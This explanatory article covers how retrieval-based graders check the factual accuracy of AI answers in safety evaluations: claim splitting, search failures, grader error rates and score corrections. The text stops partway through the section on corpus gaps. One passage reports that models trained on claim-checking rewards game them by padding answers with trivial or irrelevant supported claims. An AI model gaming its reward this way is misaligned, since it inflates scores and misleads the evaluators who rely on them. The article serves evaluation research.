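# Checking the factual accuracy of AI answers against literature databases and encyclopedias in safety evaluations

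## What it means to check an answer against a body of texts

Checking an AI answer against a reference corpus means comparing it with a body of texts that people rely on, such as an encyclopedia, a database of scientific papers or the searchable web. A grader, usually a second language model with its instructions and tools, searches the corpus, reads what it finds and decides whether the answer is correct. Safety evaluations test whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone do serious harm. Graders are useful in these evaluations because many of the tests depend on plain facts and can produce far more answers than specialists have time to read.

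### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose someone asks a model about the Greenland shark and gets this answer:

> The Greenland shark is the longest-lived vertebrate known. It reaches sexual maturity at about 50 years of age. Even sharks that seem healthy have widespread scarring in the heart muscle.

The grader splits the answer into claims, single statements that it can check one at a time. In this example, each sentence contains one claim. The grader then searches the corpus for passages relevant to each claim, a step called retrieval. Suppose the corpus is a general encyclopedia. The article on the species confirms the first claim, so the grader marks it "supported". The article gives the age of sexual maturity as around 150 years, so the grader marks the second claim "contradicted". It doesn't mention scarring of the heart, so the grader marks the third claim "not found".

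The third claim is nevertheless true. *Resilience to Cardiac Aging in Greenland Shark Somniosus microcephalus* (Chiavacci, Steffensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten sharks roughly 100 to 155 years old and found scar tissue throughout the heart muscle of every one, although they had appeared healthy at capture. A grader with access to a literature database could have marked the claim as supported. Corpus coverage is the share of true claims that a corpus can confirm. Two of the three shark claims are true and the encyclopedia confirms one of those two, so its coverage on this tiny sample is 50%.

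Reference texts often neither support nor contradict a claim. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles using only what it could recall from training, without looking anything up. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and left 30.5% unsettled. The unsettled claims presumably include both obscure truths and inventions, but these results don't show how many there are of each.

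Graders define their verdicts differently, so percentages of "supported" claims are hard to compare without reading each grader's instructions. The Wikipedia-only checker in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses one label, "unsupported", both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims it does not mention. With that label, nearly 32% of the LLMpedia claims would count as unsupported, though Wikipedia contradicts only about one in 26 of those. If some search results support a claim and others contradict it, the verdict under the instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026) is "not enough evidence", while *OpenFC* (2026) has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.

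Splitting the answer into separate claims also matters. If the first two shark sentences were joined, they would form a single claim that is half right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if the passages establish all of it, and as refuted if they contradict any part. Under these rules, the correct half would not count toward the score. This is why well-known graders such as FActScore, which uses Wikipedia, and SAFE, which uses Google Search, split answers up first.

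### How a search misses the right passage

Keyword search ranks texts mainly by how many of the query's words they contain. Search by meaning converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Many systems merge the two rankings and then use a slower, more selective model to reorder the best candidates, a step called reranking.

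The right passage can get lost at any of these steps. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, took 1,656 statements about the genes of a social amoeba, each with a known source paper, and searched for the papers among 20,447 abstracts. The source paper for a statement about the gene DetA used the name DET1, and it ranked 39th until the researchers added that synonym to the query, which moved it to first. For another statement, keyword search ranked the right paper second, but a small reranking model moved it down to 60th. A third paper ranked 54th because its abstract left out the relevant finding, and it came first once the full text was searchable. A grader that read only the top ten results of the worse search in each case would have missed all three papers and returned "not found" for statements that the literature supports.

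How often a search finds the right paper depends on the question. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, asked about solar-cell papers by title. Keyword search, alone or merged with embedding search, put a passage from the right paper among the top eight results for 94–99% of the questions. Embedding search alone did so for 62–68%. Reranking the merged list reduced its success rate to 49–65%, because the reranker ranked passages about record efficiencies from other papers higher. Including the title in the question favours keyword search, so the order of the methods may be different for questions worded another way.

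Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long the list of numbers must be if, for every possible group of k documents out of n, some query is to return exactly that group. If the group's similarity scores must beat all others by a gap of at least 2γ, the length d has to satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

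where C(n, k) is the number of such groups. With ten million documents and γ = 0.1, groups of ten need at least 61 numbers, which is no obstacle in practice. Groups of 1,000 need 4,257, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest research embeddings. A grader that wants a handful of passages is therefore well clear of the bound itself. But the bound is generous. For pairs among 100 documents it gives 4, whereas embeddings that the team optimised directly on the test needed more than 18, and strong commercial and research models failed on a test with queries as simple as who likes apples.

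A verdict of "not found" can mean either that the corpus has nothing on the claim or that the search missed the relevant text, and a reader can't tell which from the verdict alone.

### Counting the grader's mistakes

Even with the right passage in hand, a grader can err in two directions. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes as correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with human raters on legal questions. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results were:

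| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 612 | 9 |
| Grader: wrong | 108 | 271 |

The grader passed 9 of the 280 answers that people judged wrong, a false acceptance rate of 3.2%. It rejected 108 of the 720 that people judged correct, or 15%, some of them because they gave little detail.

The grader and the people agree on 88.3% of the answers. The grader accepts 62.1% of all answers and the people accept 72.0%, so random verdicts at those rates would match 55.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human raters had a kappa of 0.88 on the same task.

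Two graders can disagree badly, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when their raw agreement looks respectable. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, the checking model MiniCheck found 28.8% of 2,000 claims unsupported, while a language-model grader found 11.0%. Their kappa was 0.42 on the comments the tool quoted and 0.09 on evidence it retrieved but did not show. They agreed that a claim was unsupported in only 8.7% of cases, and the audit treats neither grader as authoritative.

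### What the grader has to go on

A grader may work with an answer key, with retrieved passages, or with neither. An answer key is a correct answer fixed in advance. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this case as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the verdict v depends on the question q, the key r and the candidate answer c, and the grader mostly compares two texts. If the grader has retrieved passages instead of a key, it has to work out from them what a correct answer would be. If it has only the question and the answer, it must rely on its built-in knowledge.

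Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tried all three on the same 4,530 answers about solar cells. They had computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the benchmark did not rest on anyone's opinion. Their best grader, Claude Opus 5.5, did as follows:

| What the grader held | False acceptance | False rejection | Cohen's kappa |
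|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.982 |
| Retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.576 |
| Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.557 |

Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so a grader that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Opus reached 84.9% agreement with no outside help, which is only 5.3 percentage points higher.

The passages hardly helped, largely because of the design. Most of the questions were about medians, counts or trends across many papers, but the grader got at most eight passages. Opus also did badly on questions about a single paper, accepting 30.0% of the wrong answers with passages and 35.0% without. One paper may report dozens of devices, so a plausible figure can belong to the wrong device. The passages helped a weaker grader, Qwen3-14B, more, raising its kappa from 0.087 to 0.226, though the answer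 key raised it to 0.673. We can infer little from these results about checking a claim like the shark's age at maturity, which one sentence in one article can settle.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a grader that relies only on an answer key gives low scores to correct answers that the key omits. Someone also has to write the key beforehand, which is seldom practical for a long answer because the model may bring up anything.

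### Agreement with a source and truth

The shark answer could have included a fourth sentence, "Parasites on its eyes leave it practically blind." *The visual system of the longest-living vertebrate, the Greenland shark* challenges this claim with genetic, anatomical and functional evidence of an intact visual system suited to dim light. Biologists had long believed the claim, according to *These Bizarre, Centuries-Old Sharks May Have a Hidden Longevity Superpower*, Scientific American's January 2026 article on the study. Older papers are still in the databases, including *Comparative Brain Morphology of the Greenland and Pacific Sleeper Sharks*, from 2019, which mentions "a degree of parasite-induced visual impairment". A grader that retrieved only papers of that age might well pass the fourth sentence.

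A verdict of "supported" therefore means that a claim agrees with a source, not that the claim is true. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) also note in *RAGVUE* that an answer may be true without support from its citations, like the claim about the shark's heart, or may rest entirely on outdated evidence. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), human raters scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and the same answers averaged 1.63 for agreement with the retrieved text and 1.24 for correctness.

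*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether a grader can notice by itself that a source is out of date. The test uses answers that cite a document which a newer one has replaced. The grader gets credit only if it names the document and faults it for having been replaced. A vague complaint about the content does not count, since it may be right by chance.

### What safety evaluations need to know

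Safety evaluations use a factual grader to check whether a model invents facts, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its answer to a dangerous request would be accurate enough to work if someone followed it.

The effect of a grading error depends on what the evaluation tests. When it tests for invented facts, false rejections make an accurate model appear to make things up. When it tests responses to dangerous requests, a false rejection hides a real hazard by marking a working answer as useless, and a false acceptance makes a confused, harmless answer look like serious help.

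Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. (RAGVUE uses the word differently, for agreement among graders.) A model that gives ten answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated on those ten if eight are right and overconfident if only five are. The Brier score reduces the match to a single number by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Either measure requires a grader to decide which answers were right. If the grader wrongly rejects two of the eight correct answers, a well-calibrated model appears to be right only 60% of the time.

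There are several kinds of evidence on these graders. Comparing their verdicts with human ones gives error rates for the kinds of answers people checked, provided the people were right. Mathematical analysis can show how those rates and gaps in the corpus affect a final score, but it cannot supply the rates. To find out what causes a mistake, researchers run controlled experiments that change one thing, such as the wording of an answer, and hold the rest fixed, though the set-ups are often artificial. Audits of encyclopedias and databases count errors in the texts themselves, but an error misleads a grader only if a search retrieves it. AI developers' safety reports show where such graders are used, but they are evidence of accuracy only where the developer also describes checking the grader.

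## How retrieval-based graders work and how far they agree with people

A retrieval-based grader scores a long answer by splitting it into claims, rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone, writing search queries, retrieving passages, giving a verdict on each claim and adding up the verdicts. Researchers have compared such graders with human raters since at least 2023. Some of the agreement figures are high, but they depend heavily on who the raters were and what material they had.

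### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Graders can split the same answer into claims in many ways. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave their splitting model worked examples. In one, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of them are that Collins was the command module pilot, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the last of these is true, so are the other two, so one fact counts three times. When human annotators revised the model's lists, they split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

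Some sentences are hard to split into claims that can be checked separately. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A grader can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing whether one led to the other.

Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "His notable film credits include The Game" is useless as a web query because it doesn't name the actor. FActScore can check such claims because it searches only the Wikipedia article on that person. Graders that search the web have to add the name, either by asking a model to rewrite every claim or, as Song and colleagues do, by showing the neighbouring sentences to the model that splits the answer into claims.

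Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines two people called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer, into one person who never existed. Each claim matches Wikipedia's information about one Hanley or the other, so the paragraph scores 100%.

The simplest search query is the claim itself. This works when a web page states the claim in similar words, but often fails otherwise. For example, Song and colleagues examined the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era, so the grader marked the claim as unsupported.

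Retrieval seems to cause more wrong verdicts than misreading does. Min and colleagues categorized 30 mistakes made by a grader built on ChatGPT. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way, and in 17%, other passages distracted the grader from the right one. The grader misjudged the right passage in only one case. Some facts can't be checked against a single passage. For example, a grader may have to read a whole article to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

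Retrieved passages don't always override a model's prior associations. A smaller grader built on Llama accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of the name, even though it had retrieved passages from the Wikipedia article, which describes Oboh as Canadian.

### FActScore: biographies against Wikipedia

FActScore has the simplest way of adding up. The score of one answer is

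supported claims / all claims,

and a model's score is the average over the prompts that it answers. Every claim counts equally. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific, checkable statements, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and hired freelancers with fact-checking experience to label the claims. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based assistant Perplexity 71.5%.

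The freelancers could use only the English Wikipedia and had to mark a claim as not supported if they could not find it there. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from Perplexity. But under this rule, a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a mistake by the model. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were true. With only 30 cases, the real share of such claims that are true could be from about 2% to 27%.

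The score also doesn't account for what a model leaves out. A model could score 100% by writing one correct sentence about each person. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and its average excludes them.

### SAFE and an F1 score that counts length

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, took the method to the open web. Their grader, SAFE, splits an answer, rewrites the claims, drops those that it considers irrelevant to the question, and runs several Google searches before it rates each remaining claim. They paired it with a score that rewards detail as well as accuracy. If S claims are supported, N are not, and the reader would like K supported claims, then

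precision P = S / (S + N),

recall R = min(S / K, 1),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

Suppose an answer has 24 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, and K is 40. Its precision is 24/30 = 0.80, its recall is 24/40 = 0.60, and its F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69. The table compares it with a short answer that has 8 claims, all supported.

| | Precision | F1 at K = 8 | F1 at K = 24 | F1 at K = 40 |
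|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer (24 supported, 6 not) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Short answer (8 supported, 0 not) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The short answer scores higher if the reader wants 8 facts and much lower if the reader wants 24, so the choice of K partly determines the ranking. Song and colleagues use the same formula in their grader, VeriScore, and set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they compare. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores. In their results, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an earlier version averaged 56.0. They attribute the gap to length, since the lower-scoring version wrote about 9 sentences per answer and the earlier one wrote about 16.

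*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the grader. However, it takes K from the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims, so K is usually lower and never higher. VeriScores from different papers can therefore measure slightly different things.

To validate SAFE, Wei and colleagues ran it on 16,011 of the claims that the freelancers had labelled for FActScore. SAFE and the freelancers agreed on 72.0%. The researchers then judged a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, searching the whole web. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases, about four times as often as with the freelancers. The March 2024 abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models* called this "superhuman rating performance", but the conference version claims only that such graders can outperform crowdsourced annotators. SAFE was also more than 20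 times cheaper than the freelancers.

Even the careful wording needs qualification, because the freelancers followed a different rule from the referees. Their instructions required them to label a claim "not supported" if it was true but missing from Wikipedia, and a referee with the whole web would mark that label wrong. Some of SAFE's 76 wins probably came from such claims. The referees also belonged to the team that built the grader, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

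The sample also leaves out the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed, where both may have been wrong. If all of those shared verdicts were right, SAFE's accuracy on the full set would be about 0.72 + 0.76 × 0.28 ≈ 93%, and any shared mistakes would lower it. The claims also all came from biographies, which are about the easiest material for such a grader. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers applied it to 38 topics but validated it only on biographies.

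### Claims that cannot or need not be checked

SAFE follows FActScore in extracting nearly everything in an answer as a claim. Song and colleagues found that its claims included "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search can verify, and "3.2 is a number", which needs no checking. A grader tends to mark claims of the first kind as unsupported, which unfairly lowers the score, while claims of the second kind raise it.

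VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as describing a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. In GPT-4's answers, it found about 3 claims per 100 sentences of short stories and 231 per 100 sentences of non-fiction. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. However, the raters were told to favour the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to extract, and SAFE ran without its relevance check. That check might not have helped much, because in a separate test it removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

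Search results may not settle a claim even when it is verifiable in principle. When annotators judged 320 of VeriScore's claims from the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then read the full web pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims, which settled one. Further searching found weak evidence against another. Like the Wikipedia-only checker mentioned earlier, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". On these figures, about 15 out of 16 claims with that label would be inconclusive.

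The annotators worked from the same search results as the grader. Three of them labelled a shared set of 50 claims and agreed unanimously on 82%, so the task was clear enough. But comparing their labels with the grader's only tests how well the grader judges claims against those results. It can't show whether the search missed the right page, because the annotators would have missed it too.

Trivial claims are a bigger problem when a model is rewarded for making them. According to *Core* (2024), a model can raise its precision score by adding vague statements that are bound to be true, or by repeating or paraphrasing its safest claims. The encyclopedia in the shark example supported one claim out of three, for a precision of 33%. If the answer had also said that the Greenland shark is an animal, is a fish and lives in the sea, its precision would have doubled to 67% without telling the reader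 anything useful. *Core* addresses this by counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for training models to be more accurate, several of which use claim-checking scores as the reward. On a common benchmark, none of the five did significantly better overall than the untrained model. One reward counted any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points across the methods that gave long answers. A developer that trains and evaluates a model with the same grader may therefore be measuring how many supported but irrelevant claims the model adds.

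### SAGE: searching, reflecting and searching again

FActScore checks claims against one article, and VeriScore runs one search per claim. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a grader for short answers that revises its searches as it goes. It writes the first query from the question alone, so a wrong answer cannot influence the search. It retrieves up to three search snippets, summarises them, and writes a short reflection on whether they support the answer, contradict it or do neither, and what evidence is still missing. It uses that reflection to write the next query. After three rounds, the model processes the whole record and gives a verdict of true or false with reasons. Grading an answer takes ten model calls and about 26 seconds, and costs less than half a cent with GPT-4o-mini.

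In one case, a model answered that the most recent perfect game in major-league baseball was Félix Hernández's in 2012. SAGE rejected the answer as outdated after its first search found Domingo Germán's perfect game of June 2023.

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of five datasets: AmbigQA (ambiguous questions), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several sources), Natural Questions (questions from Google searches), TriviaQA, and FreshQA (questions about recent events). Three graduate researchers rated 1,800 answers to the AmbigQA and HotpotQA questions. For the other datasets, GPT-4 graded the answers using an answer key, in place of people. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the human majority and GPT-4o-mini when it graded its own answers using progressively more of the SAGE procedure.

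| | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, then the verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds (full SAGE) | 0.91 | 0.70 |

At least half of the improvement came from the first search. More rounds also helped, especially on ambiguous questions, but a fourth made the results worse because redundant and irrelevant material accumulated.

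The 0.91 is the highest kappa that SAGE reached in its standard set-up. With the same grading model, kappa on AmbigQA was 0.80 for GPT-3.5's answers and 0.75 for Gemini's, and on HotpotQA it ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. Replacing the search engine Serper, which returns Google results, with Tavily lowered the 0.91 to 0.70.

The human raters judged answers mainly against the datasets' reference answers, though they could look things up when in doubt. The kappas therefore mostly measure how well SAGE reproduces the verdicts of people with an answer key. This is a narrower result than agreement with people who had researched each answer from scratch. The questions tested general knowledge and had short answers.

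Badshah and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. They attributed 32 to faulty reasoning from good evidence, 23 to a misreading of the question, 15 to missing evidence, 13 to invented reasons when the evidence was unclear, and 7 to conflicting sources, which leaves 10 unaccounted for. In one case, the question was when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before its redevelopment. The reference answer was 1978, and the model's answer was 2022. SAGE found the 1978 date in its first search but accepted the wrong answer after finding the 2022 reopening in its second, so the extra search may have done harm.

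Two features of SAGE would matter more in a safety evaluation than in a quiz. First, its instructions let the grading model fall back on built-in knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, so it can accept an answer without support from a source. Second, it gives one verdict for the whole answer. For example, it accepted an answer that correctly named the older of two tennis players but gave Sherwood Stewart's birth year as 1957, even though SAGE itself had found the correct year, 1946. In a set of technical instructions, a similar intermediate error might make them fail.

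### When the human checkers are wrong

All these validations treat human labels as the standard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such labels are. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. The specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions they had posed themselves. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

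The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly and got the other 56 wrong. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. Planted errors may be harder to spot than natural ones, but Huang and colleagues modelled theirs on mistakes that AI systems had made.

The same specialists did much better as reviewers. Over three further rounds, they read the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong AI graders and decided whether to change their own labels, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the AI was right and the specialist wrong on 40 hidden claims, and the specialist switched to the correct label on 32 of them. On another 23 claims, the specialist was right and the AI wrong, and the specialist kept the correct label on 19. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and the specialist's label stayed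 wrong on all of them. Reviewing an AI grader's work therefore helps people correct their own mistakes, but it can't be expected to reveal mistakes that the grader also makes.

High agreement between people does not show that their labels are correct, because two people who both skip the work of verifying a claim can agree perfectly. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science labelled about 8,800 items from AI research sessions and reached a kappa of 0.83 before discussing their differences. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item, which may be enough to compare a statement with a page that is already open, but verifying a single claim in a research report can take hours, according to Huang and colleagues.

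Rechecking labels only where the grader disagrees with them can raise the grader's estimated accuracy but never lower it. Huang and colleagues applied their own grader, DeepFact-Eval, to an older set of human-labelled claims and had people relabel disputed cases without seeing the original labels. The grader's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. Some of the old labels were surely wrong, but as with SAFE's 100 cases, nobody rechecked the verdicts on which the grader and the old labels agreed, so any errors they shared still counted as correct.

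### Which way the grader errs

A grader can get a model's average score nearly right while judging individual claims poorly. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the Perplexity biographies without any retrieved passages. It put Perplexity's score at 74.8%, 3.3 points above the human figure, but it was no better than random guessing at identifying unsupported claims (F1 of 25.4, against 25.7 for guessing). Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections had largely cancelled out in the average. The error rate of "less than 2%" in the abstract of *FActScore* is also a gap between average scores, and it comes from picking the best version of the grader for each system.

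ChatGPT judged individual claims far better when given retrieved passages, but most of its remaining errors were claims it wrongly accepted. As a result, it overrated InstructGPT by 5 points and ChatGPT by 7. In a small trial on summaries of language technology research papers, the grader also gave a higher score than people did, 73.6% compared with 66.2%.

VeriScore and SAFE err in the other direction, at least on specialist material. The next table compares their verdicts and those of two other graders, all running on GPT-4.1, with specialists' final labels for 621 claims from the reports in Huang and colleagues' study. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for grading. The false acceptance rates are estimated from the published precision and recall.

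| Grader | Accuracy | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 20% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 70–80% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 20% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a grader that accepted everything would have beaten both SAFE and VeriScore. Those two read only search snippets and often reject a claim when the snippets don't mention it. GPT-Researcher reads more widely but accepts passages as evidence when they are merely on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context and asks follow-up questions about each document it finds. It costs an estimated $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher. Its lead over the other graders is probably somewhat overstated, because the specialists had revised their labels after reading its verdicts.

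GPT-Researcher is clearly more accurate than SAFE overall, but both make errors that matter for safety evaluations. If they were used to check the technical claims in an answer to a dangerous request, SAFE at these rates would miss more than half of the correct claims, and GPT-Researcher would accept most of the wrong ones.

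## What grader mistakes and corpus gaps do to a score

If we know how often a grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, we can use simple algebra to calculate how far its mistakes shift a model's score and correct for them. Gaps in the corpus also lower scores, sometimes by enough that the worse of two models scores higher. Mistakes that the grader shares with the tested model are harder to correct, because they make the grader more likely to accept that particular model's wrong answers.

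### The reported score and its correction

Let p be the model's true accuracy, f the grader's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. The grader passes a share 1 − r of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so it reports an accuracy of

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

Solving for p gives the correction

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − r).

Suppose a grader reports 80% accuracy, passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones. Then the model's true accuracy is p = (0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.70 / 0.75 ≈ 0.93, about 13 percentage points higher than reported. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction as a classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test, and traces it to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on disease screening.

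The same grader can also make a model's score too high. Its two kinds of mistake cancel when the model's true accuracy, p, equals f / (f + r), which is 0.40 here. The reported score is too low when true accuracy is above that point and too high when it is below. For example, a model that is right 10% of the time would score 17.5%. In the solar-cell experiment with retrieved passages, true accuracy was close to the point where the mistakes cancel, so the grader's errors had little net effect on the score.

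If f and r are the same for two models, their reported scores differ by

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − f − r)(p₁ − p₂).

A true gap of 10 points is therefore measured as 7.5 points in the same direction. The factor 1 − f − r, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In the DeepFact comparison on specialist claims, J was about 0.2 for SAFE and between 0.2 and 0.3 for GPT-Researcher. But at those error rates, a model with 60% true claims would score about 33% with SAFE and about 90% with GPT-Researcher.

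### When the correction fails

Someone has to estimate f and r from answers that people have labelled, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people label 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and the grader rejects 9 of the 60 and passes 4 of the 40. The estimates are again r = 0.15 and f = 0.10. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

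[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − f − r)²,

where n is the number of test answers, m₀ the number of labelled wrong answers and m₁ the number of labelled correct ones. With 1,000 test answers, the corrected score in the example is 0.93 ± 0.12 at 95% confidence. Treating f and r as exact would suggest ± 0.03. Most of the uncertainty comes from r, because most of the model's answers are correct. Labelling 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones would narrow the margin to about ± 0.10, and Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot sample to find a good split.

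In this example, having people label 100 random test answers and ignoring the grader would give a margin of about ±0.05, which is narrower than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a grader's two error rates are both 12.5%, so that J is again 0.75, correcting its scores beats using the labels alone only when the model's true accuracy is between about 26% and 74%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

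The labelled sample can have a different share of correct answers from the test, provided that f and r stay the same. Audits often report the share of the grader's verdicts that are right, but that figure depends on the model's accuracy. With f = 0.10 and r = 0.15, 89% of the answers that the grader passes are correct if the model is right half the time, and 99% are if it is right nine times in ten. Amatya and colleagues checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts and found that, where both human annotators agreed, it was right on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Those percentages would change for a model with a different accuracy, even if VeriScore's f and r stayed the same.

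A bigger problem is that f and r may differ between models. Suppose models A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the grader passes 10% of wrong answers from either. It rejects 15% of A's correct answers but only 5% of B's, perhaps because B states its answers more plainly. Their reported scores are 0.70 and 0.78. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 0.80 and 0.91, so a false gap of 8 points grows to nearly 11. The gap grows because the correction divides by J, and it grows more with a poor grader, which has a smaller J.

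*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well for Qwen (J = 0.38) but barely at all for Gemma (J = 0.09).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
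|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections avoided the confident error but were too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them by

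λ × (grader's score on the test answers − grader's score on the labelled answers),

where λ shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor. It got the direction right here but overstated the lead. On mathematics questions the two models were nearly tied, and the grader's J did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a similar J for both models as necessary for sharing error rates, but not sufficient.

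Error rates may also differ between topics, so a team that measured SAFE's error rates on biographies could not assume that they held for specialist research reports. A corrected score below 0 or above 1 is a warning sign. For example, a reported accuracy of 0.90 with f = 0.10 and r = 0.15 gives p = 1.07, so at least one of the three numbers must be off, either because of sampling error or because the error rates were measured on different answers.

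### Counting claims that the corpus does not settle

Even a perfect grader can give misleading scores if the corpus has gaps. Suppose model A writes about obscure subjects, where 90% of its claims are true and the corpus can confirm 70% of the true ones. Model B writes about well-known subjects, where 80% of its claims are true and the corpus can confirm 90% of the true ones. For both models, the corpus contradicts half of the false claims and supports none of them.

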